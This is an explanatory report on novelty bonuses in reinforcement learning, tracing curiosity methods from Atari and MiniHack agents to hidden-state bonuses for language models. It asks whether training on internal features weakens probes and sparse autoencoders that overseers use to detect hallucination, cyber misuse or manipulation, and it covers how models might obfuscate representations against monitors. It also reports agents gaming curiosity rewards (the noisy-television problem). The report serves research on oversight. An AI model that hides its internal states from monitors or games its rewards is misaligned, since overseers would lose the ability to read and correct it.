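# Rewarding a model for novelty in its own internal features, and the effect on oversight

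## What it means to reward a model for its own internal features

Language models compute lists of numbers, known as hidden states or activations, for every piece of text they read or write. Some reinforcement learning methods now reward a model when the hidden states behind one answer are unlike those behind other answers, so that the model tries solutions it would otherwise rarely produce. The people who oversee models also use hidden states. They apply methods from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, to look for signs that a model is inventing facts, helping with a cyberattack or deceiving its user. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training on hidden states makes them less useful for oversight.

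### Learning from scored answers

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how it works for language models. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually receiving a reward only when the answer is complete. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can compute that reward, giving 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 if not. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

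In each training cycle, the model samples several answers to a prompt, the checker scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For each answer, the algorithm finds the change to the weights that would make that answer more likely and multiplies it by the score, which determines the size of the change and whether it is reversed.

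Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is among the most widely used algorithms of this kind. It grades each answer against the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. Aᵢ is the answer's advantage, which serves as the multiplier. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that, with k right answers out of G, the size of the model's update scales with √(k(G − k))/G. For eight attempts, this is 0.33 when one is right, 0.5 when four are, and zero when none are.

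*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) writes out the steps that lead to the zero. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every numerator 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) No answer ranks above any other, so the model learns nothing from the problem, however many tokens it generated. Eight right answers also produce zero, but the model has little left to learn from that problem. The zero matters more when all the answers are wrong, because those are the problems the model cannot yet solve.

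Such groups are common on hard material. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the affected problems the "dead zone" and reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard problem set with sixteen attempts at each problem. This measure is called pass@16, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the share of all-wrong problems correlated at −0.86 with the model's relative performance across training checkpoints. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model will fail more problems outright whatever the cause.

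*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies. Some methods resample groups with identical rewards, some predict which prompts will be uninformative and skip them, and some compute an advantage from the model's uncertainty about each token. *Max Out GRPO Signal* describes another remedy, which starts the model partway along a known solution. Exploration bonuses change the reward itself by adding an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the model's predictions or internal states rather than from success at the task. Answers can then get different scores even when the checker marks them the same. A novelty bonus is an intrinsic reward that is larger the less an answer resembles earlier answers or others in its group.

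*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes the method closest to the subject here, which adds a small novelty bonus to the checker's reward. The method withholds the bonus when every answer in a group is wrong, because including it there hurt performance, even though one would expect it to matter most in those groups. The formula for the advantage suggests a reason. Take four wrong answers with bonuses of 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008. Dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, nearly as large as those for being right or wrong, so training would push the model strongly toward the most novel wrong answer. With the bonus withheld from these groups, it can help on unsolved problems only indirectly, by keeping the model's answers varied enough on other problems that a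 later attempt at an unsolved one succeeds. By contrast, Yang and colleagues describe a method called i-MENTOR that gives its novelty reward only to incorrect answers.

### What overseers read in the hidden states

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, reproduces a machine-written biography of the actress Grace Kelly. According to the biography, the young Kelly put on amateur plays at her family's sprawling estate, "Kylemore Manor", but no such estate existed. This invented estate will serve as the example from here on.

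As a model processes the word "Manor", each layer of the network produces a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, called the hidden state for that word at that layer. The hidden state encodes much of the information the model has computed about the text so far, such as that this is a name, that the name belongs to a house, and perhaps that the model has little basis for the name. A feature is a direction or pattern in these vectors that carries one such piece of information, whether or not a person can name it.

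A probe is a small classifier that reads one property out of the hidden state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

z = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w a list of learned weights and b a constant; a high z means that the property is present. Prasad and colleagues use a somewhat richer design, but the training recipe is typical. They had a stronger model with web search label claims as supported or hallucinated, then trained a probe to predict the label from hidden states. On claims it had not seen, the probe reached an AUC of 0.94. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random hallucinated claim above a random supported one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

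Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require someone to decide in advance what to look for. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) defines an SAE as a network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. The few non-zero entries are the active features. Researchers label features by looking at what activates them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a language model ten texts that activate a feature and ten that do not, and asks it to infer the difference. For the Kelly biography, the active features might include ones for stately homes and for the theatre. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's examination of its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features that matter more to an overseer, labelled "strategic manipulation"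 and "avoiding suspicion".

Overseers use these tools to monitor deployed models and to audit models before release. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute its hidden states anyway, and the best probes performed as well as a language model acting as monitor at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has deployed such probes. A probe can also score every token as the model writes it, so it can flag harm in the middle of an answer (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). But probes have known weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues found, for example, that those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. For auditing, Anthropic experimented with SAE features and other interpretability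 methods in the alignment assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6.

### Paying for the unusual and paying for the meaning

Discussions of "training on internals" often conflate two rewards that have little in common except that both are computed from the model's internal features. A novelty bonus depends on how different those features are, while a feature reward depends on what a feature means.

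Suppose a model writes eight biographies of Grace Kelly and only one mentions Kylemore Manor. A feature reward built on a probe for truthfulness would lower that biography's score. A novelty bonus might well raise it, since a detail that appears in none of the others can help set its hidden states apart. Tuyls and colleagues average the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer and compute an elliptical bonus, which measures how poorly a set of other vectors covers a given one. The calculation doesn't use truth or any other property a person has labelled. Any pressure toward truth comes from the checker, which gives a right answer a reward of 1, while the bonus adds at most 0.01.

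The two rewards also act on different directions in the hidden states. A feature reward targets a property that overseers may want to read, such as whether the model represents its own claim as true. A novelty bonus favours whichever directions vary between answers. Tuyls and colleagues spread the effect more widely by projecting the hidden states onto a new random set of directions at every training step. Most experiments on whether training makes a probe less reliable use rewards or penalties tied to a labelled property, so applying their results to novelty bonuses is an inference.

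### Whose features, and by what route

Two design choices determine what a model could do to raise such a reward without earning it.

Frozen features come from a fixed copy of the model, usually one saved before training, while live features come from the model in training and change as it learns. With frozen features, a given text always produces the same hidden states, so the model can alter its reward only by writing something else. With live features, a probe may receive different hidden states for the same text a week later because the network has changed. Prasad and colleagues compute their training rewards from the frozen base model, and so do Tuyls and colleagues, although running the extra copy makes each training step take about 1.37 times as long as with plain GRPO.

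How far live features move during training varies a good deal. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through ordinary GRPO on a coding reward, with no reward for internal features. The score of a probe fitted to the base model and then left unchanged fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of one refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so some of the drop came from the unchanged probe going out of date. By contrast, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports reinforcement-learning checkpoints whose hidden states had hardly moved, with cosine similarities to the base model of 0.9998 or higher (1 means the same direction).

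"Frozen" can describe a probe or the features it reads. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares "frozen" probes with repeatedly updated ones, but both kinds read the model being trained. A frozen probe in this sense is a fixed readout of features that can still change, and it gives none of the protection that frozen features give.

The other choice is how the score enters training. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), distinguishes adding a probe's score to the reward from adding it to the loss, the quantity that training drives down, and differentiating through it. In the reward, the score is a plain number. The GRPO update, leaving out some refinements, is a sum over the sampled answers:

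Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

The term ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction that makes answer yᵢ to prompt x more likely, and the probe's score affects only the multiplier Aᵢ. All the answers in a group come from the same weights, so comparing them can favour one text over another, but not one way of encoding the same text over another. Taufeeque and colleagues prove the general point in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, and a review of this literature, *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, explains its limits. The model can still learn to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons, and its hidden states can still shift as a side effect of learning to write differently.

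Training puts direct pressure on the features when the gradient passes through the readout. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* penalises each token by max(0, 1 + z), where z is the score of a probe for harmfulness or dishonesty. The gradient gives the change to each trainable weight that would lower z fastest, and that change may leave the text much the same. This method requires live features, computed by the model being trained. A frozen copy receives only the finished text, and because text consists of discrete tokens, no ordinary gradient runs back through it to the model that generated it. The hidden-state bonus of Tuyls and colleagues takes the cautious option in both choices, since it uses frozen features and treats the score as a plain number.

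Three questions remain in dispute. The first is whether a model can collect the reward by changing how it represents its answers, or by some other trick, without the change in behaviour that the reward was meant to produce. The second is whether overseers can still read a model's features accurately once training has rewarded them. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) warns that a monitor may stop being reliable when it becomes a target. The third is whether developers will come to use interpretability mainly to build stronger models, and so make the tools they need for checking those models less reliable.

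## How curiosity rewards came to depend on learned features

Novelty bonuses are older than language models. Researchers developed them for agents, programs that see the state of a game or simulated world, choose an action and see what follows. When a reward comes only at the end of a long maze, an agent that moves at random may never find it, so the designers add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

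total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The coefficient β sets the weight of the novelty bonus. To design a bonus, a researcher has to decide when two states count as alike. Over about a decade, researchers moved from using tables of visits for this to using neural networks that turn images into features.

### Why counting fails on images

The simplest bonus is based on a count of visits. An agent that has visited a state s a total of n(s) times receives a bonus of 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s) for returning, so the bonus shrinks with each visit. This works in a small maze with numbered squares, where the agent returns to exactly the same state, but camera images almost never repeat. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose camera picks up moving trees outside the window, a clock or a television screen. Every image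 is unique, so every count stays at 1, and the robot would receive the same bonus for standing still as for entering a new room.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced the count with an estimate from a density model, which assigns each state x a probability ρ(x) based on the states seen so far. Training the model once more on x raises that probability to ρ′(x). If the model were a plain table with N visits to x out of n in total, the two values would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

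N̂(x) = ρ(x)(1 − ρ′(x)) / (ρ′(x) − ρ(x))

A small rise relative to ρ(x) means x, or something much like it, was already familiar, so even an image the agent has never seen can have a count above zero. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) reports that the method made substantial progress on Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard Atari game, and describes a related method that counts entries in a hash table of features. The density model in the first method, and the features in the second, determine which images count as the same place.

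### Prediction error in a learned feature space

Another line of work goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 proposed rewarding an agent for prediction errors. As *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) recounts, the agent trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its bonus is the size of the model's error. Places the agent knows well become predictable and stop earning a bonus.

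When an agent observes images, the simplest curiosity reward is its error in predicting pixels. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem with this reward using an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps earning a bonus for watching something that doesn't affect it. The researchers wanted features that represent only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as an approaching vehicle.

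Their intrinsic curiosity module gets such features by guessing actions. An encoder φ turns each image into a vector of 288 numbers. An inverse model g takes the vectors for two successive images and guesses which action came between them:

âₜ = g(φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁))

Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to make the guesses accurate. Leaves don't help with the guess, so nothing pushes the encoder to represent them. A forward model f then predicts the next vector from the current vector and the action:

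φ̂(sₜ₊₁) = f(φ(sₜ), aₜ)

The bonus is the error of that prediction, with a constant η to set its scale:

bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

These are live features, because the encoder keeps learning throughout the run. But the encoder is separate from the policy (the network that chooses actions), which can influence the features only by collecting different experience.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a 3D game, on a map of nine rooms with one reward at the goal. When the agent started 270 steps from the goal, it always reached it with the module and never without curiosity. From 350 steps away, the agent with the module succeeded in 66% of runs and a version with pixel-based curiosity never did, though each method was run only three times. The researchers then replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The agent with the module still achieved a perfect score on the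 270-step task, but the pixel-based version, which had solved it without the noise, did much worse.

### Curiosity without a task

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone, with no task reward, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They used the game score only to see what the agents had learned. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every time step alive is enough for an agent to get a high score.

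The bonus was the forward-prediction error just described, computed in four feature spaces. Burda and colleagues argued that good features should be stable (the same image always gives the same vector), compact (small and free of irrelevant detail) and sufficient (nothing important is missing). None of the four feature spaces was certain to have all three properties.

| Features | Source | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
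|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random | A network with random weights, never trained | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Inverse dynamics | An encoder trained to predict the agent's action | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | An encoder trained to compress and rebuild the image | No | Yes | Yes |

Curiosity rewards based on pixels performed badly in every environment, and those based on autoencoder features were somewhat unstable. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The inverse-dynamics agents beat the random-feature agents in only 55% of games, so a network that had learned nothing about a game was nearly as good a basis for curiosity as one trained on it. Burda and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of Atari graphics and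 partly to the stability of random features, which give the forward model a fixed target that is easier to predict.

Learned features transferred better to a level that looked different. After curiosity training on the first level of Super Mario Bros., both kinds of agent had a head start on the second level, which looks similar. On the third, where the colours shift from day to night, only the agent with inverse-dynamics features had a head start. This difference was found on one pair of levels in one game, and Burda and colleagues asked for a wider test.

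The high scores are also partly due to how the games were designed. In Breakout, each brick the ball removes leaves a less familiar pattern, so an agent looking for unfamiliar patterns earns points by accident. Designers tend to show players new things as they progress. In games where they had not, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than a random one.

### Imitating a random network

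If random features work, the prediction problem can be simpler still. Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a few months later, uses two networks. The target f has random weights and never changes. The predictor f̂ trains on the images the agent has seen, learning to reproduce the target's output for each. The bonus for an image x is the remaining error:

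bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

A trained network makes smaller errors on inputs like those it trained on, so a large error in predicting the target's output suggests an unfamiliar image, even though that output has no particular meaning. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number in the training set increased.

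Here the features are frozen and only the predictor is trained. A frozen network can't adapt to its inputs, so if the images vary little in raw scale, the random features may hardly vary either. Burda and colleagues therefore had to rescale every input.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must avoid deadly obstacles and collect keys, and rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. The method averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus, 3,700 for the best earlier comparable method and 4,753 for an average human. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the 2016 pseudo-count agent had explored 15. One longer run visited all 24 rooms and finished the level.

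For comparison, the team kept the random features and almost everything else the same but had the predictor forecast the features of the next image from the current image and action. The average score fell to 400, so the same features gave very different results depending on what the network had to predict.

The method found no positive reward in Pitfall!, and in Private Eye it scored 8,666 against a human average of 69,571. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, it rarely learned to save keys for the last two doors, which requires giving up easy points early on. Once an agent had collected the rewards it could reach reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience and so still produced a curiosity reward.

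### The noisy television

The score fell to 400 points because the forecasting agent settled into moving back and forth between two rooms, where its predictions kept failing. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random to guard against memorised solutions, so an agent near the edge of a room could not tell whether its next step would take it through.

Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment about an agent in front of a screen of static. If the screen shows 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 every time, however long the agent watches. In a quiet corridor, the error falls toward zero after enough visits. An agent that maximises prediction error will therefore end up watching the screen.

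Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish noise already present in the environment from noise that the agent's own action triggers. The intrinsic curiosity module coped with the first kind in the white-noise test. The large-scale study tested the second by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning with both inverse-dynamics and random features, although some agents did eventually reach the goal reliably. Training the encoder to predict the agent's action doesn't prevent this problem, because a change of channel is good evidence that the agent chose that action, so training favors keeping information about the screen. Burda and colleagues write that such an agent "can reward itself without making any actual progress", which is a small instance of what theorists call a delusion box.

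Random network distillation removes one source of the problem, because its target network always gives the same output for the same image, but it still rewards an agent for watching a screen that keeps showing new images. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the effect in a grid of rooms, one of which added a random value to the observation. An agent trained with random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as one trained with a goal-directed method. Its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with about 8% for the other agent, so the success rate did not reflect much of the wasted time.

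Most proposed fixes try to separate what the agent has yet to learn from what cannot be learned. Schmidhuber's own fix, also from 1991, rewards improvement, measured as the error before a training step minus the error after it. Improvement is hard to measure on a single observation. If a screen shows 0 or 1 at random and a 1 appears, a training step moves the prediction from 0.5 toward 1, which reduces the error on that observation but makes the next one no easier to predict.

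Hou and colleagues replace the single measurement with an average. A second network learns the average error that the previous version of the model made in a given situation, and the bonus is that average minus the current error (both on a log scale). Assuming the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, they prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. In tests with noise, their agent explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than the agents it was compared with. Bhaskara and Wang subtract an estimate of the error that will remain after learning is done. That estimate is 0.5 for the random screen, so the bonus there falls to zero, while an unfamiliar corridor still gives one. Their method learned faster than random network distillation and exact counts, but only in a small grid world built to contain both kinds of place. A small model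 also can't distinguish noise from a pattern too complex for it to learn, so the agent would get no bonus for either.

Other fixes need more computation, more data or stronger assumptions. One trains an ensemble of models and rewards the agent when their predictions disagree. The disagreement vanishes at the random screen once all the models predict 0.5, but the agent has to train and run every one of them. Another method subtracts the model's estimate of the noise. Hou and colleagues say this estimate takes a great deal of data to become reliable, and until then the noise dominates. Methods that measure distance from earlier states in the same episode need strong assumptions about the space of states. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) instead computes its bonus from features that reflect how states follow one another in time. Its agent covered a whole grid world despite a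 noisy region, though this was a single test.

A perfect fix of this kind would stop an agent from chasing noise, but not from pursuing the many things that are new and learnable yet useless.

### Novelty within an episode

Henaff and colleagues encountered that gap in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. Each episode generates a new map, so it makes more sense to check whether the agent has seen a state in the current episode than whether it has ever seen it. Three leading methods for such games combined their main bonus with a count of state visits that restarted each episode. When Henaff and colleagues removed the count, all three failed to learn in simple test mazes.

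Even with the count, the methods' success depended on what they counted. A MiniHack observation includes a picture of the map, the agent's statistics and a line of text such as "the wall is solid rock". It also includes a clock, which makes nearly every observation unique. NovelD, one of the three methods, failed on all but two of 16 tasks when it counted whole observations. Counting only the agent's position gave excellent results on the nine navigation tasks but failed on all seven tasks that required using objects. Counting only the text reversed the pattern. Even whether doors began open or closed could matter, because opening a door prints a message and walking through an open one does not.

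Their alternative, E3B, replaces the count with an elliptical bonus, b = φᵀC⁻¹φ, where the matrix C summarizes the feature vectors already seen in the episode. If every state had its own coordinate, the bonus would be roughly 1/n(s). The features come from an encoder trained to predict the agent's action, as in the intrinsic curiosity module, so they change during training. In the published algorithm, though, the encoder changes only between episodes, when C is reset, so the bonus never compares vectors from different versions of the encoder.

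E3B outperformed every other method tested across the 16 tasks, without being told which part of the observation to use. It did significantly worse when a fixed random network replaced its encoder, unlike in Atari, where random features had worked nearly as well as learned ones. One likely reason is that a random network cannot discard a clock in the observation. E3B also did significantly worse when it took its features from the policy network. This is weak evidence against hidden-state bonuses, which also take their features from the network that acts or a copy of it. The evidence is weak because a game-playing policy starts with no learned features, while a language model already has rich ones before reinforcement learning begins.

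These results came from a simplified game with fewer actions. With all 78 actions available, neither E3B nor any other method could solve the object tasks. Trying to pay when there is no shopkeeper, or to fight when there is no enemy, only prints a message that may be new to the agent in that episode. Agents learned to collect these messages. Henaff and colleagues suspect that E3B's encoder kept the text because it reveals which action the agent took. They solved the problem by removing the useless actions. That remedy is hard to apply to a language model, because every action it takes produces text.

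### What researchers still use

All three methods were still in use in 2026. Park and Lee (2026), in *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information*, tested a new method for simulated robots against the intrinsic curiosity module and random network distillation, and by default measured novelty with a fixed random encoder. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) extends random network distillation by using many random targets instead of one, and *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a bonus from random features without training a predictor. Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, still use features that change during training, taken from an autoencoder updated at every step. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction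 Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) compares E3B with NovelD in tasks that require memory, and notes that neither bonus guarantees that the best behaviour under the combined reward is also the best for the task.

Researchers have also applied these methods to language models. According to Yang and colleagues, i-MENTOR adapts random network distillation and other methods borrow from the intrinsic curiosity module and pseudo-counts, but nobody had compared them on a shared benchmark. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies random network distillation to a language model's hidden states, with a separate target for each layer it uses. In its preliminary experiments, the signal was cleaner in several intermediate layers than in the last layer alone. The targets are frozen, but the hidden states they take as input can still change, as with a frozen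 probe. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adapts the elliptical bonus that Tuyls and colleagues designed for language models.

What counts as new now depends on what hidden states encode. Some token-level bonuses reward improbable words, and Yang and colleagues warn that a model can increase these bonuses by writing incoherently. They also caution that many different-looking answers may follow the same line of reasoning. A bonus computed from hidden states will help a model find new solutions only if those states distinguish a new method from the old one reworded.

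## The case that hidden states are a good guide to new answers

Tuyls and colleagues asked whether the knowledge already in a language model's hidden states could guide the search for new solutions. Their method, RepExp (representation-based exploration), provides the strongest evidence that it can.

### The worry about sharpening

Reinforcement learning could improve a model's mathematics by teaching it solutions it would never have written, or by making it more likely to write solutions it already finds occasionally. Researchers call the second effect sharpening. Tuyls and colleagues cite growing evidence, including a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, that standard training methods mostly sharpen.

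That evidence comes largely from pass@k. Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves one problem in half of its attempts and another in one attempt out of fifty. Its average pass@1 is 26%. With 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both, so its average pass@256 is 99.7%. Now suppose training raises the first success rate to 100% and lowers the second to zero. Both averages become 50%, so the trained model is better with one attempt but worse with many, a pattern researchers call diversity collapse.

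GRPO can easily produce this outcome. With eight attempts per problem, the model almost always gets a mixture of right and wrong answers to learn from on the easier of the two problems. On the harder one, all eight answers are wrong about 85% of the time, and then the model learns nothing from them. Most updates therefore come from the easier problem, and the habits they reinforce may crowd out the rare approach that solved the harder one.

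Reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen existing behaviour. Game-playing agents learn complex behaviour from scratch, so they have nothing to sharpen. Tuyls and colleagues also cite work in which much longer training, with periodic resets of the reference model, raised a language model's pass@k above that of its base model. Careful selection of training problems helps too, but they argue that good data is becoming a bottleneck. They propose rewarding the search for new behaviour directly.

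### From an answer to a bonus

Older novelty bonuses are awkward to apply to text. Simple counts fail on long answers, as they do on camera images. The intrinsic curiosity module and random network distillation can handle large spaces, but each needs extra networks, which add complexity when the main model is large. An elliptical bonus needs only linear algebra on vectors that a language model already computes. Statisticians have used related methods since at least 1960 to decide which experiments to run.

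RepExp first turns each answer into one vector. As a model reads an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x, its last layer produces a hidden state h(x, y₁…yₜ) at each token t. RepExp averages them:

h̄(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ h(x, y₁…yₜ)

Tuyls and colleagues compared averaging the hidden states with using only the one at the final token or the token before it. They tested this on the Game of 24, where the model must combine four integers to make 24. Averaging found a correct answer with less than half as many samples.

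RepExp next multiplies the average by a random matrix made mostly of zeros, which shortens it from thousands of numbers to 32 in most of the training experiments and 128 in the hardest. It then subtracts the group's mean vector to remove what all the answers have in common, such as the topic.

The bonus compares each resulting vector h with the whole group:

Σ = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + h₂h₂ᵀ + … + hₖhₖᵀ

bonus(h) = hᵀΣ⁻¹h

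The matrix Σ records how much the answers extend in each direction. I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ ensures that Σ has an inverse. Taking the inverse gives more weight to directions that the answers cover poorly.

Take four answers and two dimensions, with λ = 1, and leave out the subtraction of the mean for now. Three answers use the same method and have the vector (1, 0). The fourth uses another and has the vector (0, 1). Each of the first three adds 1 to the top-left entry of Σ, and the fourth adds 1 to the bottom-right entry:

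Σ = [1 0; 0 1] + 3 × [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [4 0; 0 2]

The inverse has 1/4 and 1/2 on its diagonal, so each common answer gets a bonus of 1/4 and the unusual one gets 1/2. Subtracting the mean widens the gap between these bonuses. The common answers become (0.25, −0.25) and the unusual one becomes (−0.75, 0.75), which gives bonuses of 0.05 for each common answer and 0.45 for the unusual one.

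The formula has a justification in linear regression. If a straight-line rule is fitted to predict some quantity from the vectors already in the set, the bonus for a new vector limits how wrong the rule's prediction for it can be. The less the existing vectors constrain that prediction, the higher the bonus. Tuyls and colleagues also build on a 2025 proof by Foster and colleagues that exploring with such bonuses saves computation, although the proof covers only a simplified language model with frozen features.

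During training, Σ includes the answer being scored. This keeps every bonus between 0 and 1, which makes its size easier to control. Σ is also reset for each group, so answers from earlier training steps don't count. If the four answers in the example were split evenly between the two methods, Σ would be [3 0; 0 3] and all four would get 1/3. The bonus therefore encourages variety within a group, and an answer can keep receiving it as long as it stays uncommon there. A curiosity bonus in a game, by contrast, fades as the agent gets to know a place.

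### When the bonus weight cancels

The reward for answer i is

rᵢ = cᵢ + βbᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, bᵢ is the bonus and β is its weight. Tuyls and colleagues set β to 0.01, which looks too small to do harm. But if all the answers are wrong, every cᵢ is zero and GRPO's advantage becomes

Aᵢ = (βbᵢ − βb̄) / (βσ_b) = (bᵢ − b̄) / σ_b

where b̄ and σ_b are the mean and standard deviation of the bonuses. The weight cancels. With bonuses of 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the common answers get an advantage of −0.58 and the unusual one gets +1.73. Those are exactly the advantages the group would have if the fourth answer were the only right one, and a β a hundred times smaller would make almost no difference.

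Some variants of GRPO drop the division by the standard deviation, which would make β matter again, but RepExp keeps it. RepExp's public code is an add-on to verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, and the training script in verl's *Recipe* (2025) explicitly turns the division on. RepExp therefore relies on withholding the bonus from all-wrong groups.

In a mixed group, the checker's reward far outweighs the bonus. Suppose one of the three common answers in the example is right. Its advantage is +1.73. With β at 0.01, the other two common answers get −0.579 and the unusual wrong answer gets −0.574. The difference between the wrong answers is too small to matter much in any single update.

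The script in verl does leave the bonus on for groups in which every answer is right, so the weight cancels there just as it would in an all-wrong group. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such groups, but RepExp pushes the model at full strength toward the less usual of its eight correct solutions. This follows from the formula and the settings, though Tuyls and colleagues don't discuss it. It may explain how a bonus at most a hundredth the size of the reward for a right answer can visibly change a model. Much of the exploration may come from training the model to vary its solutions to problems it has already mastered. Turning the bonus off for these groups too, which the code allows, would test the idea, but the paper reports no such run.

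The settings also make the raw bonuses nearly equal. Eight vectors with their mean subtracted usually span seven independent directions, which all fit within 32 dimensions. If λ, which the code sets to 0.01, is small compared with the spread of the vectors, every bonus is close to 7/8, however different the answers are. Nearly equal bonuses have almost no effect in a mixed group, but in an all-right group, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain.

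### Choosing among answers already written

Tuyls and colleagues first tested their measure of novelty without any training. This avoids the common problem that a bonus can fail in training for reasons unrelated to how well it measures novelty. They had each model write a pool of answers to a question, 6,400 for most tasks, and then chose answers from the pool one at a time for checking. RepExp makes these choices without using any information about which answers are right. It starts with a random answer and keeps adding the one with the highest elliptical bonus relative to those already chosen.

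The score is samples-to-correct, the average number of answers checked until a right one turns up. Choosing at random from a pool of N answers, c of them right, takes an average of (N + 1)/(c + 1) checks. A pool of 6,400 with 63 right answers would take about 100.

The tasks were school and competition mathematics (the GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2025 problem sets), basic Python programming (MBPP+) and the Game of 24. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families. RepExp beat random choice for most combinations of model and task. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, it improved samples-to-correct by more than 50% on every task except AIME.

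Stronger models gained more. When the researchers ranked the models by pass@1 on each task, the strongest almost always benefited, while the weakest, such as the half-billion-parameter Qwen, gained nothing or did worse than with random choice. This fits the claim that the benefit comes from what the hidden states encode. If any vectors that spread the answers apart were enough, a weak model's hidden states should have worked too. But this is a correlation across a few models, and a stronger model also writes better wrong answers, which could make its pool of answers easier to search.

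RepExp helped most on harder questions. The researchers sorted the questions by how many attempts another model, GPT-4o mini, needed to solve them. On the hardest Game of 24 questions, RepExp with the model Phi-4 needed a third as many checks as random choice. Easy questions leave less room for improvement because the first or second answer is usually right.

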